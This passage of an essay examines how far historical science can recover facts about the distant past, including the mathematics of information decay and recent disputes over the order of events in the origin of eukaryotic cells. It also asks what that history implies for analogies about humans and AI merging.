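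Scientists can go a long time without enough evidence to choose between explanations, even when they have the object in their hands. Cleland's example in 2002 was a Martian meteorite found in Antarctica, which had become one of the most studied rocks on Earth. About a quarter of the magnetite crystals in its carbonate globules had a shape and purity that researchers knew only from certain bacteria. Some researchers called the crystals a smoking gun for life on Mars. Others replied that an unknown chemical process might make the same crystals, and nobody could find a second trace that was equally hard to explain without life.

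Derek Turner, a philosopher of science, thinks that many ties between hypotheses about the past will be permanent. Lewis's asymmetry implies that traces exist, but they may be so small, scattered or complicated that nobody could ever read them. Some processes also destroy information. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of a ball released from the rim of a smooth bowl. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, so its final position is no evidence of where it was released. Turner applied the point to dinosaur hearts in his 2007 book *Making Prehistory*. Scientists "can never manufacture a smoking gun", so if fossilisation destroyed every heart, they cannot recover the evidence.

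Cleland replies that Turner confuses degraded information with destroyed information. Turner predicted in the same book that nobody would ever know what colour dinosaurs were. A year later, researchers found grains of pigment in a fossil feather from a bird that lived alongside the dinosaurs, and in 2010 two teams worked out colour patterns for small feathered dinosaurs. Turner has since treated his mistake as a lesson about when to predict that scientists won't find something out.

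Another philosopher, Ben Jeffares, replies that a real bowl might have a track in its dust, or a smear of grease that the ball picked up from somebody's hand. Only a perfectly isolated system would erase its history completely, and few natural systems are perfectly isolated.

These replies make it rash to declare any fact about the past unknowable, but they are less help to someone who needs a particular fact now. Scientists could work out a dinosaur's colour because some feathers had survived as fossils. Dust on a bowl is useful only until someone cleans it, and a living lineage can erase evidence of its past as it copies and alters its genes in every generation. Information about an ancient cell may still exist in the chemistry of rocks or the genomes of living organisms, but biologists may not be able to read it, and it may not concern the point on which the rival accounts disagree.

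### Evidence that is not a trace

The philosopher Adrian Currie makes a broader case for optimism in his 2018 book *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, though he accepts that old traces are often poor. *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences* (Currie 2019) describes how an event's effects spread and diversify over time, which gives scientists more places to look, while each effect grows fainter and some disappear. Whether scientists can recover the event depends on the balance between these processes. But Currie says they don't have to rely on traces alone.

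Scientists can also use the way past events depend on one another as evidence. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand several centuries ago, and the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, disappeared soon afterwards. Archaeologists can connect the settlers to the birds, as well as each to its own remains. Dependencies may also constrain the history of early cells. A gene that came from the bacterial guest cannot have reached the host's chromosomes before the two met. But biologists first need traces to establish that the gene came from that guest and not from some other bacterium.

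Scientists can also compare the event with similar ones. The kiwi forages on the forest floor at night and, like some nocturnal mammals, relies more on smell and touch than on sight. Kiwis and these mammals evolved that reliance separately, so the mammals are evidence about why the kiwi has it. This kind of comparison needs independent cases, but all living eukaryotes trace back to a single origin. Insects and plants that contain captured bacteria are only a partial substitute, because their cells were already complex when the bacteria entered them. Biologists still disagree about how much of that complexity the first host had.

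Scientists can use models and experiments to produce evidence on demand. Palaeontologists have made birds run through mud to learn how stride length relates to speed, which helps them interpret fossil footprints. Turner (2013), in *Historical geology*, notes that Cleland's account leaves out models, as well as conclusions that rest on a pattern across thousands of fossils rather than any single find. He sees these as additions to her account rather than refutations.

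However, an experiment on early life usually shows only what could have happened. In 1953 Stanley Miller and Harold Urey passed electric sparks through methane, ammonia, hydrogen and water and obtained amino acids. Many people took this as a test of the idea that life began in a "primordial soup", but Cleland points out that it tested only whether sparks could make amino acids from those gases. Chemists later made amino acids under many other conditions, and most scientists came to doubt that the early atmosphere contained much methane or ammonia.

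Currie's strongest point may be that scientists keep finding new ways to use old material. A rough hypothesis can also lead them to evidence they had not realized was relevant. For instance, when geologists had good reason to think that ice had once reached the tropics, they began looking for evidence of whether the oceans had frozen over completely or stayed partly open. Biologists studying early cells have learned far more from DNA sequencing than from new fossils. Sequencing let them link the host to the Asgard archaea, even though no intermediate form survives.

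But progress can also make older conclusions less secure. Currie and Turner cite work by the philosopher Maureen O'Malley on how biologists reconstruct the relationships among early eukaryotes. Biologists had often assumed that the simplest living forms belonged to the oldest branches. Molecular evidence cast doubt on this assumption, which many earlier family trees had relied on. A forecaster who had drawn a lesson from one of those trees would have had to abandon that lesson.

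In his review of Currie's *Rock, Bone, and Ruin*, Miyake objects that other kinds of evidence can exist without being strong. They justify optimism only if they make up for what the traces lack, and Currie rarely estimates how much they add. In *Metaphorical Ripples*, Joyce Havstad (2019) accepts Currie's case against relying on traces alone but thinks he has not shown that lost information is rare. She imagines an ancient disease that devastated soft-bodied animals and left no mark on any fossil. Nobody could say how often such things happened or how much they mattered, so she recommends agnosticism about how much of the past scientists can usually recover.

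Currie is confident that historical scientists will discover a great deal, but he concedes that he is much less confident about which particular facts they will discover. An argument about AI that relies on the early relationship between two microbes needs one specific fact, and general confidence in historical science isn't enough to assume that scientists will discover it.

*Stepping Forwards by Looking Back* (Currie, 2020) calls underdetermination a bad way to frame the difficulty, because progress also depends on how scientists generate, store and manage their data. The complaint is reasonable, since the debate has concentrated on how much evidence time destroys. For inherited features, though, scientists can calculate how much has been lost.

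### How information about an ancestor decays

Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, ask how much the present state of a lineage reveals about its past state. Sober is the philosopher who described the bowl, and Mike Steel is a mathematician. They use a measure called mutual information, which is how much, on average, someone learns about one thing by observing another:

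I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, and the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is zero, and observing one variable reveals nothing about the other.

A theorem about random processes shows that the mutual information between past and present shrinks exponentially towards zero over time. It applies when the next state depends only on the current one, the chances of moving between states stay constant, every state can eventually lead to every other, and the process is not locked into a fixed cycle.

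The simplest example is a feature with two forms, such as the presence or absence of a gene. Suppose that a lineage switches from either form to the other at the same rate m, so that mt is the number of switches to expect over a time t. At the start, the lineage certainly has its original form. As time passes, the probability that it has the original form and the probability that it has the other one approach each other, and the gap between them shrinks as e^(−2mt). Since the two probabilities add up to 1, they are:

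probability of the same form = (1 + e^(−2mt)) / 2

probability of the other form = (1 − e^(−2mt)) / 2

Now suppose a biologist finds that a living descendant has the gene. The likelihood ratio in favour of the ancestor having had it too is the first probability divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = (1 + e^(−2mt)) / (1 − e^(−2mt))

The values in the table's third column are calculated from a starting belief that the two ancestral forms are equally likely. The last column gives the mutual information as a share of the information the biologist would need to be certain.

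| Expected changes (mt) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the ancestor had the same form | Share of the information that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 91% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 68% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.3 | 57% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 1.005 | 50.1% | 0.0004% |

If the feature changes about once in a billion years, a living descendant is good evidence about an ancestor from 100 million years ago, weak evidence about one from a billion years ago, and almost no evidence about one from three billion years ago. Sober and Steel mention a convention that evidence is strong when the likelihood ratio is at least 8. A single descendant of a two-billion-year-old ancestor would meet that standard only if the feature changed less than once in about 16 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe.

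Some features change very slowly. The genetic code has stayed almost the same in every known lineage because altering it would disrupt nearly all of an organism's proteins at once. This is partly why biologists are so confident about a universal common ancestor but so unsure about much else. The asteroid impact was also a comparatively easy case because its traces were minerals that had barely changed since, and they lay in the same layer of rock all over the world.

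Fossils do not remove the problem. An ancient fossil may belong to a relative of living organisms rather than their ancestor. Fossils mostly preserve hard parts, so they rarely show an organism's genes or chemistry. Fossils also deteriorate, and the same mathematics may apply to them.

### When many descendants help

Scientists usually have evidence from more than one living lineage, because an ancestor can have many descendants. If 100 lineages separated immediately after the ancestor and then evolved independently, with one change expected in each, about 57 should have the ancestral form and 43 the other form. Each lineage provides a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, and lineages with opposite forms cancel out, but the surplus of 14 gives a combined ratio of 1.3 to the 14th power. Using the unrounded value of 1.3, that is about 45, which is strong evidence.

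The number of lineages needed rises steeply with time. With three expected changes in each lineage, about 170,000 independent lineages would be needed to expect a combined ratio of 8.

Real lineages split repeatedly instead of all separating at the start, so close relatives share part of their history and are not independent evidence. Mathematicians have shown that in the symmetric two-state case, if each lineage splits in two at regular intervals, there must be about six splits for every change expected along a lineage for some information about the first ancestor to survive indefinitely. With fewer splits, that information disappears even though the tree keeps growing. Sober and Steel note that, for a fixed number of descendants, early separation into independent lineages preserves more information in this case, although the reverse can be true for some features with five or more forms.

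Scientists can also know more about an older event than a more recent one if the older event left more descendants. A hundred living species might provide more information about their distant shared ancestor than about a later ancestor shared by only two of them.

If an early event affected living organisms only through their common ancestor, those organisms can provide no more information about the event than the ancestor would have. They cannot supply information that the ancestor had already lost. Mathematicians call this the data processing inequality.

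Living eukaryotes are seriously limited as evidence about the origin of complex cells. By Kay and colleagues' dates, at least 400 million years passed between the probable start of the partnership and the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes. Sequencing thousands more species can improve the picture of that ancestor, but these species can provide evidence about the earlier period only through traces that remained in the ancestor's genome. Living archaea and bacteria provide separate evidence about the two partners because their lineages branched off earlier, but those lineages did not take part in the merger.

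Biologists can learn more by comparing thousands of genes than by studying one feature, because weak evidence from many genes adds up, as it does from many lineages. This depends on a good model of how the genes change. If the model is wrong in the same direction for all of them, more data will make biologists more confident of a false conclusion.

### Exceptions, and the effect of natural selection

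Sober and Steel show that information about the past can last indefinitely. In their model, a population has a fixed size, and at each step one individual reproduces and one dies. Every individual has either trait A or trait B. Without mutation, one trait eventually takes over and the other can never return, so the surviving trait remains evidence about the population's initial mix of traits even after an infinite time.

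Suppose the population has 100 members and all of them now have A. We want to know whether 90 members or only 10 had it at the start. If chance alone determined who reproduced, the probability that A would spread to every member equals its original share of the population. The likelihood ratio in favour of 90 over 10 is therefore 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9.

Natural selection changes the answer. With a starting number of i or j individuals that have A, the ratio becomes:

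likelihood ratio = (1 − cⁱ) / (1 − cʲ)

The number c is below 1 if selection favours A and above 1 if it works against A. With c at 0.9, the ratio for 90 against 10 falls to about 1.5, because A would probably have taken over from either starting point. With c at 1.1, the ratio rises to about 3,300, because a harmful trait hardly ever takes over unless it starts out common. Selection that favours the more common trait also preserves more information than chance does, and selection that favours the rarer trait preserves less, at least when the smaller starting number is below half the population. The ranking stays the same over long but finite times if mutation is rare enough.

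Darwin similarly noticed that fins are poor evidence of a close relationship between whales and fish, because fins are so useful in water. Useless or harmful features that two species share are much better evidence.

Writers who use deep-time precedents are usually interested in innovations that succeeded, but selection can make it hard to tell how a successful innovation began. If DNA spread because it was more stable than RNA, for example, selection could have made it dominant whether it was rare or common at first. Its presence in every cell today would then be weak evidence about how it started out.

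By contrast, in some processes that move in separate steps, information about the past can fall to exactly zero after a finite number of steps, just as one perfectly random shuffle removes all trace of a pack of cards' original order. How much information survives depends on the feature, how fast it changes, what kind of selection acts on it and how its lineages branched, so Sober and Steel's results do not support a general claim that deep time makes everything unknowable.

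### From knowing that it happened to knowing how

Evidence can show that an event happened without showing how. Cleland cites the unusually high proportion of light carbon in grains of rock about a hundredth of a millimetre across as evidence that life existed 3.8 billion years ago. Living things take up light carbon more readily than heavy carbon, and the proportion is hard to explain without them. But the carbon does not show whether those organisms stored their genes in DNA, RNA or something else.

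The order of events is often harder to recover than the events themselves. A cell would end up with both a nucleus and mitochondria whichever it gained first. To tell which came first, biologists need evidence that depends on the order, because no amount of evidence showing only the finished cell can settle the question.

Scientists can even be unsure how many events there were. Palaeontologists once thought that the Permian period ended, about 250 million years ago, with a single extinction lasting millions of years. With better fossils and dating methods, they found two extinctions about 10 million years apart, with a recovery between them.

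The same traces may also be compatible with several causes. Currie is confident that people were mainly to blame for the loss of the moa, which happened only about 600 years ago on isolated islands. He is much less sure that people wiped out large animals across the world during the last ice age. In North America, humans arrived as part of a wider invasion that included wolves, and the climate was changing dramatically then. Mammoths clearly disappeared from the continent, but it is hard to isolate the human contribution.

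Predicting an event is harder than establishing that one happened. Cleland (2012), in *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, illustrates this with two volcanoes. Geologists can confidently infer that an enormous eruption occurred at Yellowstone 2.1 million years ago, because a small part of the ash and debris is enough to establish it. They find it much harder to predict when Vesuvius will next erupt, because an eruption depends on many conditions, some of them unknown, and won't happen if any one of them is missing.

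Rainey and Hochberg's comparison has the same difficulty. The fact that an archaeon and a bacterium became one organism does not show which conditions made their loose association permanent, so nobody can check whether people and AI meet those conditions. The history would support a warning about dependence if the partners came to depend on each other before either gained control, but a different warning if one partner had control from the beginning.

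The speed of a takeover also matters, because it determines how long people would have to respond. Kay and colleagues' estimate for the date of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes spans 130 million years, which is too wide a range to distinguish a change that took a century from one that took a million years.

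## How secure the account of eukaryogenesis is

Biologists are much surer about which organisms took part in eukaryogenesis than about how it happened. Few dispute that an archaeon and an alphaproteobacterium were involved, or that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes already had mitochondria. A few eukaryotes have none today, apparently because their ancestors lost them. *Phylogenetic ancestry of Metamonada proteins points to a common origin of mitochondria* (Záhonová, Doležal and colleagues, 2026) supports a common origin for the mitochondria of all eukaryotes.

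The evidence about the archaeon is more recent. The review *Asgard archaea* describes how researchers first identified these microbes from DNA in North Atlantic seabed sediment. Their genomes contained many genes that biologists had thought only eukaryotes had, including genes for reshaping membranes and moving material around the cell.

Researchers still disagree about where eukaryotes branch off. Some had placed them inside the Heimdallarchaeia, one group of Asgard archaea. *Deep origin of eukaryotes outside Heimdallarchaeia within Asgardarchaeota* (2025) added 223 new genomes and moved the branch to a point before all sampled Heimdallarchaeia diversified. Forterre (2025), in *Extensive lateral gene transfer between proto‐eukaryotes and Heimdallarchaeia suggests their close association*, doubts the usual picture altogether. He examined family trees of individual proteins and found eukaryotes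 next to Heimdallarchaeia in only a minority. He suggests that early eukaryotes and these archaea may share genes because they lived close together and exchanged them.

The larger disputes are about what the two cells were like when they joined, how many other microbes contributed, and whether complexity depended on the energy that mitochondria supply. In early-mitochondrion accounts, two simple cells joined and complexity evolved afterwards. The best known of these is the hydrogen hypothesis, which William Martin and Miklós Müller proposed in 1998. In late-mitochondrion accounts, the archaeon's descendants evolved an internal skeleton, compartments and perhaps a nucleus before they acquired the bacterium.

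Some accounts even dispute that the host was an archaeon. Eukaryotic membranes are chemically like those of bacteria, not archaea, so if an archaeon was the host, its descendants must have replaced their membranes. The syntrophy hypothesis avoids this difficulty by proposing that a bacterium took in an archaeon, which became the nucleus, before the ancestor of mitochondria arrived. (Syntrophy is an arrangement in which microbes live off one another's chemical products.) But a change of membrane is not impossible. Tobiasson and colleagues point out that researchers have engineered living bacteria with mixed membranes, although these usually do less well than normal ones.

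### How a molecular clock dates a gene duplication

Biologists cannot determine the order of events from fossils. The oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils are about 1.78 billion years old, roughly the age of the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, and no living species preserves an intermediate stage. Biologists have therefore used duplicated genes to infer the order.

A cell sometimes makes an extra copy of a gene by mistake. Its descendants inherit both copies, which collect different changes and may take on different jobs. If animals, plants and other distant branches of the eukaryotes all have both copies, the duplication probably happened before their last common ancestor lived. The differences between the copies give an idea of how long before:

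age of the duplication = changes in each copy since the duplication ÷ changes per billion years

Suppose a gene has collected 35 changes along each line of descent since the last common ancestor lived 1.75 billion years ago, a rate of 20 changes per billion years. Suppose each of the gene's two copies has collected 50 changes since the duplication. If the rate was constant, the duplication happened 2.5 billion years ago, 750 million years before the last common ancestor.

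The rate at which genes change varies over time. A relaxed molecular clock allows the rate to differ from branch to branch, and uses fossils and the rest of the genetic data to estimate how much. But we can infer only the rate multiplied by the time from genetic changes alone, so without other evidence, a short branch with fast change looks the same as a long branch with slow change.

Kay and colleagues began with a tree of life based on 62 marker genes and 18 fossil calibrations, which are fossils of known age that limit when particular groups could have split. Eukaryotes have genes from both archaea and bacteria, so they appear in this tree twice, once in each group. Any split between two groups of eukaryotes must have the same date in both places, which provides an extra check on the dates. The team then dated duplications in 135 gene trees, 95 of archaeal origin and 40 of bacterial origin.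 A single gene is too short to date well, so they used the dates from the main tree as limits.

| Point in the history | Kay and colleagues' estimate (billion years ago) | Range of earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The host's lineage splits from known archaea | 3.05–2.79 | 2.90–2.09 |
| The mitochondrial lineage splits from known alphaproteobacteria | 2.37–2.13 | 2.70–0.91 |
| The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 | 2.39–0.95 |

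No branching point in a gene's family tree corresponds to the merger, so the table has no row for it, and Kay and colleagues had to infer its date from gene duplications. Gene duplication is much more common in eukaryotes than in bacteria, so a run of duplications in the alphaproteobacterium's genes suggests that those genes were already part of a eukaryote-like cell. The run starts about 2.2 billion years ago. Some of the earliest duplicates now work in the nucleus, and others help bring proteins into the mitochondrion.

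By then, according to the clock, 85 per cent of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin had already happened. The genes for actin, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton, began duplicating about 2.8 billion years ago. Genes for carrying material between compartments also duplicated early, as did those for the machinery that copies DNA into RNA, which split into three specialised types. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host had a skeleton, internal compartments and at least the beginnings of a nucleus before the bacterium arrived, and they reject accounts in which the mitochondrion came early. They do not claim that the host was as large or as complex as a modern eukaryotic cell.

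Much of their argument depends on when the lineage that led to mitochondria separated from its free-living relatives, which was 2.37 billion years ago at the earliest on these dates. The ancestors of mitochondria cannot have moved into the host before that split, so any older duplication in the host must have happened before they moved in. The argument would be weaker with some of the earlier estimates, which put the split as far back as 2.70 billion years ago and so leave the host less time to become complex alone.

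### What the duplications leave open

An old gene duplication does not prove that an old structure existed. The two copies may have done the same job for hundreds of millions of years before one took on a new role, so the date of the duplication is only the earliest possible date for that role. Even if 85 per cent of the host's duplications came before the mitochondrion, a much smaller share of the genes' modern functions may have.

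The method also leaves out genes that first appeared during eukaryogenesis and have no known relatives in archaea or bacteria, because the clock cannot date their duplications reliably. This group includes the genes for many parts of the nuclear pores, through which material enters and leaves the nucleus. The evidence for an early nucleus therefore comes mostly from proteins that work inside it today.

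The limits from the main tree also favour younger dates for bacterial duplications, because a bacterial duplicate cannot be dated as much older than the bacterial lineage itself. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that their conclusion held when they substantially varied the dates in the main tree.

Tria, Brueckner and colleagues had used duplications to reach the opposite conclusion in their 2021 paper, *Gene duplications trace mitochondria to the onset of eukaryote complexity*. They searched 24,571 gene trees from 150 eukaryotic genomes and identified 713 duplications that had occurred by the time of the last common ancestor. Genes of bacterial origin had duplicated significantly more often than genes of archaeal origin. To explain this, they proposed that copies of the mitochondrion's genes kept entering the host's chromosomes, starting before the cell became complex.

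Tria and colleagues counted duplications, whereas Kay and colleagues dated them. A large number of bacterial duplicates is good evidence that the mitochondrion supplied genes, but it does not show what the host was like when the first of those genes arrived. Kay and colleagues' sample isn't neutral either, because they could only use gene families that were similar enough across species to align well. Archaeal genes tend to change less, which may be why more of them qualified.

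*Timing the origin of eukaryotic cellular complexity with ancient duplications* (2020) falls in between. It places duplications in genes for the cell's skeleton and internal transport among the earliest events, and the expansion of most other gene families after the mitochondrion arrived. On this account, the host already had some complexity, which then increased drastically. Three teams have drawn different conclusions from the same type of evidence, and only the most recent of them dated the duplications in years.

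### Whether oxygen damage stretched the dates

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, argues that the clock estimate for the host may be wrong. Mitochondria use oxygen, and some of it turns into reactive molecules that damage DNA. Even on the lowest estimate he cites, this happens to one oxygen molecule in 500. The archaeon lacked the defences that the bacterium had evolved against oxygen, so its genes may have mutated very quickly once the bacterium lived inside it. Natural selection would also have favoured changes that repaired or made up for the damage. In a clock analysis, this short burst of change could look like a much longer period of slow change.

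Speijer's evidence is that after the merger, the mitochondrion's protein-making and energy-producing machinery gained about 75 new parts, which at first only supported components that mutations had weakened. This did not happen with plastids, which entered cells that were already fully eukaryotic. He reasons that if a bacterium used to oxygen needed that much repair, an unprepared host would have needed more.

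In the earlier example, the gene collected 15 changes between its duplication and the last common ancestor, which would take 750 million years at a steady rate. At ten times that rate, it would take only 75 million. A smaller increase would be enough to undermine the late-mitochondrion account. If the clock dates a duplication in the host to 2.8 billion years ago, but it happened after the bacterium arrived 2.2 billion years ago, the gene must have changed faster than the clock allows. With the last common ancestor at 1.75 billion years ago, the gene would have collected 1.05 billion years' worth of change in at most 450 million years, which requires an average of at least 2.3 times the assumed rate.

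Tobiasson and colleagues give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They tested an older dating method that compares the amount of change in a gene before the last common ancestor with the amount since. The genes for the mitochondrion's energy production presumably all arrived together, so they should have given similar results, but the results differed by a factor of more than 100. Tobiasson and colleagues suggest that a gene changes faster when it has to adapt to an unfamiliar cell. Kay and colleagues' relaxed clock is more flexible than the method that failed this test, but they too accept that rates during eukaryogenesis probably varied in more complicated ways than any current method can capture.

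The oxygen argument has a gap, though, because many of the bacterium's genes moved into the host's chromosomes, where reactive oxygen would have damaged them too. The burst should then have stretched the dates of some bacterial duplications as well, unless those genes needed far fewer repairs because they already suited a life with oxygen. Nobody has yet measured how large that difference would be.

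Speijer also concedes that the relative timing of the duplications may be accurate even if the dates in years are not. The importance of this concession depends on which duplications he means. If the clock is right only about the order of the host's own duplications, they could all have followed the bacterium's arrival. If it is also right that most of them came before the bacterial duplications, then the host was becoming complex first and Kay and colleagues' main conclusion still holds. He says that they may well be right, and that a large majority of researchers in the field favour a complex host.

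### Simple relatives and missing ones

Speijer's other objections concern living organisms. He asks why the host's closest living relatives are so simple if the host was complex. *Isolation of an archaeon at the prokaryote–eukaryote interface* describes the first Asgard archaeon grown in a laboratory, after more than a decade of work. The cell is about 550 nanometres across and has long, branching arms but no visible internal structures like those of eukaryotes.

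That species was only a distant relative of the host. In October 2026, Imachi, Nobu and colleagues reported two strains from the Heimdallarchaeia in *Eukaryotes’ closest relatives are internally simple syntrophic peptidotrophic archaea*. These also have arms and small membrane bubbles but no lasting internal membranes. One has a gene for an enzyme that eukaryotes use to respire oxygen, yet it cannot grow in even a little oxygen unless oxygen-using microbes are present. Imachi and colleagues think it uses the enzyme to neutralise oxygen rather than respire it. They infer that the archaeal ancestor of eukaryotes may have been just as simple inside, which would make the change to a eukaryotic cell a large one.

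Other observations point the other way. 科技日报's *海底古菌带来真核生物起源新线索* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article, mentions cultured Asgard archaea with membrane-enclosed compartments, some of which contain smaller compartments. Researchers have identified hundreds of Asgard species from their DNA but grown very few.

Biologists need a microscope to determine a cell's layout because genes are a poor guide to it. *On the origin of the nucleus* gives the example of two related archaea, one with a single membrane compartment and the other with two. Nobody can currently tell from their genomes which one has two. Reconstructions of the ancient host have the same limitation because biologists have only genes to work from.

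However, simple relatives are only weak evidence against Kay and colleagues. On their account, the host's lineage evolved most of its complexity after it separated from all known archaea. Simple relatives are therefore about as likely on this account as they are if the complexity came from the merger. The new strains are more of a problem for Tobiasson and colleagues, who suggest that the ancestor already had internal membranes when the lineages split.

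Speijer's remaining puzzle is why no complex cells survive from lineages that never had mitochondria. Biologists spent decades looking for them, and *Endosymbiotic selective pressure at the origin of eukaryotic cell biology* describes this supposed intermediate group, the archezoa, as elusive. If complex cells flourished without mitochondria for hundreds of millions of years, some might be expected to survive. Cells with mitochondria may have outcompeted them, but Speijer thinks this explanation fits badly with an account that gives the mitochondrion such a small role.

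But any lineages that branched off in the 400 million years or more between the bacterium's arrival and the last common ancestor have also died out. Those cells did have mitochondria, and whatever wiped them out could also have wiped out their relatives without mitochondria. The missing group slightly favours the early account, because a longer complex stage would have had more chances to leave a survivor.

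Speijer says that finding an archaeon that has a nucleus and can engulf other cells would settle the question. Failing to find one would be less informative, because researchers have grown so few of these archaea.

### How many partners contributed

Tobiasson and colleagues studied where eukaryotic genes came from rather than when they arose. They compared families of eukaryotic proteins with those of archaea and bacteria, and estimated which group was most likely each family's closest relative. In the core set of 4,290 protein clusters with reasonably clear ancestry, Asgard archaea accounted for half of the statistical weight. Asgard ancestry was dominant in the machinery for copying and reading genes and in much of the machinery for sorting and transporting proteins. The alphaproteobacterium's contribution was small and almost entirely limited to the mitochondrion.

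Tobiasson and colleagues take this as evidence that the mitochondrion was acquired late. But an archaeal host would have supplied many archaeal genes no matter when the bacterium arrived, and those genes could have taken on new functions afterwards. A gene's ancestry is good evidence of which partner contributed it, but much weaker evidence of when it took on its present function.

About a third of the core clusters had their closest match in neither Asgard archaea nor alphaproteobacteria. Tobiasson and colleagues found little pattern among them and attributed them to horizontal gene transfer, in which a cell picks up genes from an organism that is not its parent. They saw no sign that another microbe had come to live inside the host cell.

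Five months later, Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, gave those other bacteria a much larger role. They reconstructed the proteins of the last common ancestor from three overlapping sets of 100 eukaryotic species and traced the following shares of those proteins to particular sources.

| Source | Share of the ancestor's protein families |
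|---|---|
| Alphaproteobacteria | 3.99% |
| Myxococcota, another group of bacteria | 3.92% |
| A group of viruses that includes giant viruses | 3.32% |
| Asgard archaea | 3.28% |
| Planctomycetota, a third group of bacteria | 2.24% |

The shares are small because a third of the families had no detectable relatives outside eukaryotes and strict filters excluded many others. The 3.28 per cent for Asgard archaea is therefore not directly comparable with Tobiasson and colleagues' figure of one half, which refers to a different set of proteins. Even so, Tobiasson and colleagues describe a dominant archaeon with only small contributions from bacteria other than the ancestor of mitochondria, whereas in the other study one group of those bacteria contributed about as many traceable families as that ancestor did.

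A gene can appear to come from the wrong group if its true relatives are missing from the database. Bernabeu and colleagues tested for this by removing all alphaproteobacteria from the database and checking where the method placed alphaproteobacterial genes. Most went to the next closest group, the gammaproteobacteria. The genes attributed to Myxococcota and Planctomycetota did not follow that pattern, so mislabelled mitochondrial genes are unlikely to explain them.

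The viruses probably acted partly as carriers, moving genes from one microbe to another. This is the newest part of the proposal and needs more support, because a gene shared by a virus and a eukaryote may have travelled in either direction. Bernabeu and colleagues note that genes move more often from eukaryotes to viruses than the reverse, and they filtered their results to allow for this.

They also tried to put the contributions in order, placing Asgard archaea first, then Planctomycetota, then the mitochondrial ancestor and Myxococcota at about the same time. This order is less secure than the list of sources because it relies on the same kind of branch-length comparison that gave Tobiasson and colleagues inconsistent results. The genetic evidence also does not show whether any of the extra bacteria lived inside the host, on its surface or nearby, or even which partner was the host.

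Arnau Sebé Pedrós, a genome researcher in Barcelona, says that all three *Nature* papers, by Kay, Tobiasson, Bernabeu and their colleagues, largely agree that the mitochondrion arrived late. A fourth paper, *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*, places its arrival after that of the nucleus, cytoskeleton and internal membranes. This agreement is the best reason to think that a late arrival is more likely than not.

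These four studies are weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because all four rely on family trees of genes from living species, and a burst of rapid change in the ancient host could have misled several of them in the same way. Three independent studies, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a late mitochondrion, would have a combined ratio of 27. If they all shared the same possible error, the combined ratio could be little more than 3.

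### Whether complexity needed the mitochondrion's energy

Nick Lane and William Martin argued in 2010 that no cell could have become complex without mitochondria. A large genome takes a lot of energy to run, mainly because the cell has to make proteins from it, and mitochondria give a cell much more energy for each gene. If they are right, the merger had to come early, because the host would not have had enough energy to become complex beforehand.

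*The Common Ancestor of Archaea and Eukarya Was Not an Archaeon* objects that some eukaryotes have lost their mitochondrial genomes and kept most, if not all, of the features that distinguish eukaryotic cells. This shows that a cell can maintain those features without the full energy supply, but not that it could have evolved them without it, since evolving them may have taken more energy than maintaining them does.

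The energy argument still has supporters. *Functional Specialization of Clathrin‐Independent Endocytic Routes*, a review of how cells take in material, uses it to explain how eukaryotes got the energy for larger genomes and internal transport. Kay and colleagues think the early stages did not require mitochondria. The two positions may be partly compatible, since a small archaeon could have evolved a skeleton and some compartments without mitochondria, and then needed them to become a large cell with a large genome.

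### How the order of steps changes the lesson for AI

The eukaryotic cell supports different lessons about humans and AI, depending on which history is correct.

| History | What happened in the cell | What it would suggest about humans and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early mitochondrion | Two simple partners joined, and their union produced the complexity | A merger could create something far more complex than either side |
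| Late mitochondrion | A host that was already complex absorbed a simpler partner | The better organised side would absorb the other |
| Many contributors | A lineage collected genes from many neighbours over a long period | People and AI might change a great deal without a single decisive merger |

Rainey and Hochberg's comparison is most dramatic if the mitochondrion came early. The merger would then have made complex life possible, and a union of humans and AI might start something equally new. If the mitochondrion came late, the host had evolved much of its complexity before the merger. The merger still mattered enormously, but it would be a poor example of two equals becoming something greater.

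The late account also makes it harder to decide whether humans correspond to the host or the guest. Human societies already have laws, institutions and power stations, and AI is the newcomer. That would make humans the host, and the precedent would suggest that they absorb AI and stay in charge. But AI systems may become better organised than people before any merger, which would make humans the guest. The history of the cell is equally compatible with both assignments, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

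Rainey's warning that humans could end up like mitochondria also depends on whether the host was already complex before the two cells joined. If it was, the bacterium became subordinate to a cell with elaborate machinery for managing its own parts, and the warning would apply mainly to a future in which AI had built up comparable machinery before people came to depend on it. If both partners were simple, control must have developed after they joined, so an early advantage might not protect whoever holds it.

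One part of the comparison holds under either order. Rainey and Hochberg start with a loose association that deepens into dependence. The cultured Asgard archaea rely on other microbes to live, and the host may well have done so before it took in the bacterium. But these archaea still live beside their partners as separate cells, so dependence is not enough to cause a merger.

The length of the process is also uncertain. Kay and colleagues' figure of more than a billion years depends partly on which archaea biologists have sampled. If someone discovered a closer relative of the host, the split between them would be more recent and the process would seem shorter. Speijer's burst of mutation would also shorten the process. But on Kay and colleagues' dates, even the stage after the bacterium's arrival was very long, and Bernabeu and colleagues reject the idea of a one-off event.

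Anyone who uses eukaryogenesis as a precedent must therefore choose which part of it AI is supposed to resemble. The bacterium entered the host, lost the ability to live alone, and had many of its genes move to the host's chromosomes, possibly at very different times. For a warning about losing control, the most relevant event is probably when the host began to supply and manage the proteins inside the bacterium. Kay and colleagues date duplications in the machinery that imports those proteins to between 2.24 and 1.99 billion years ago. The bacterium arrived by about 2.2 billion years ago, so the host may have gained this control almost immediately or some 200 million years later.

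## How secure the account of the origin of DNA is

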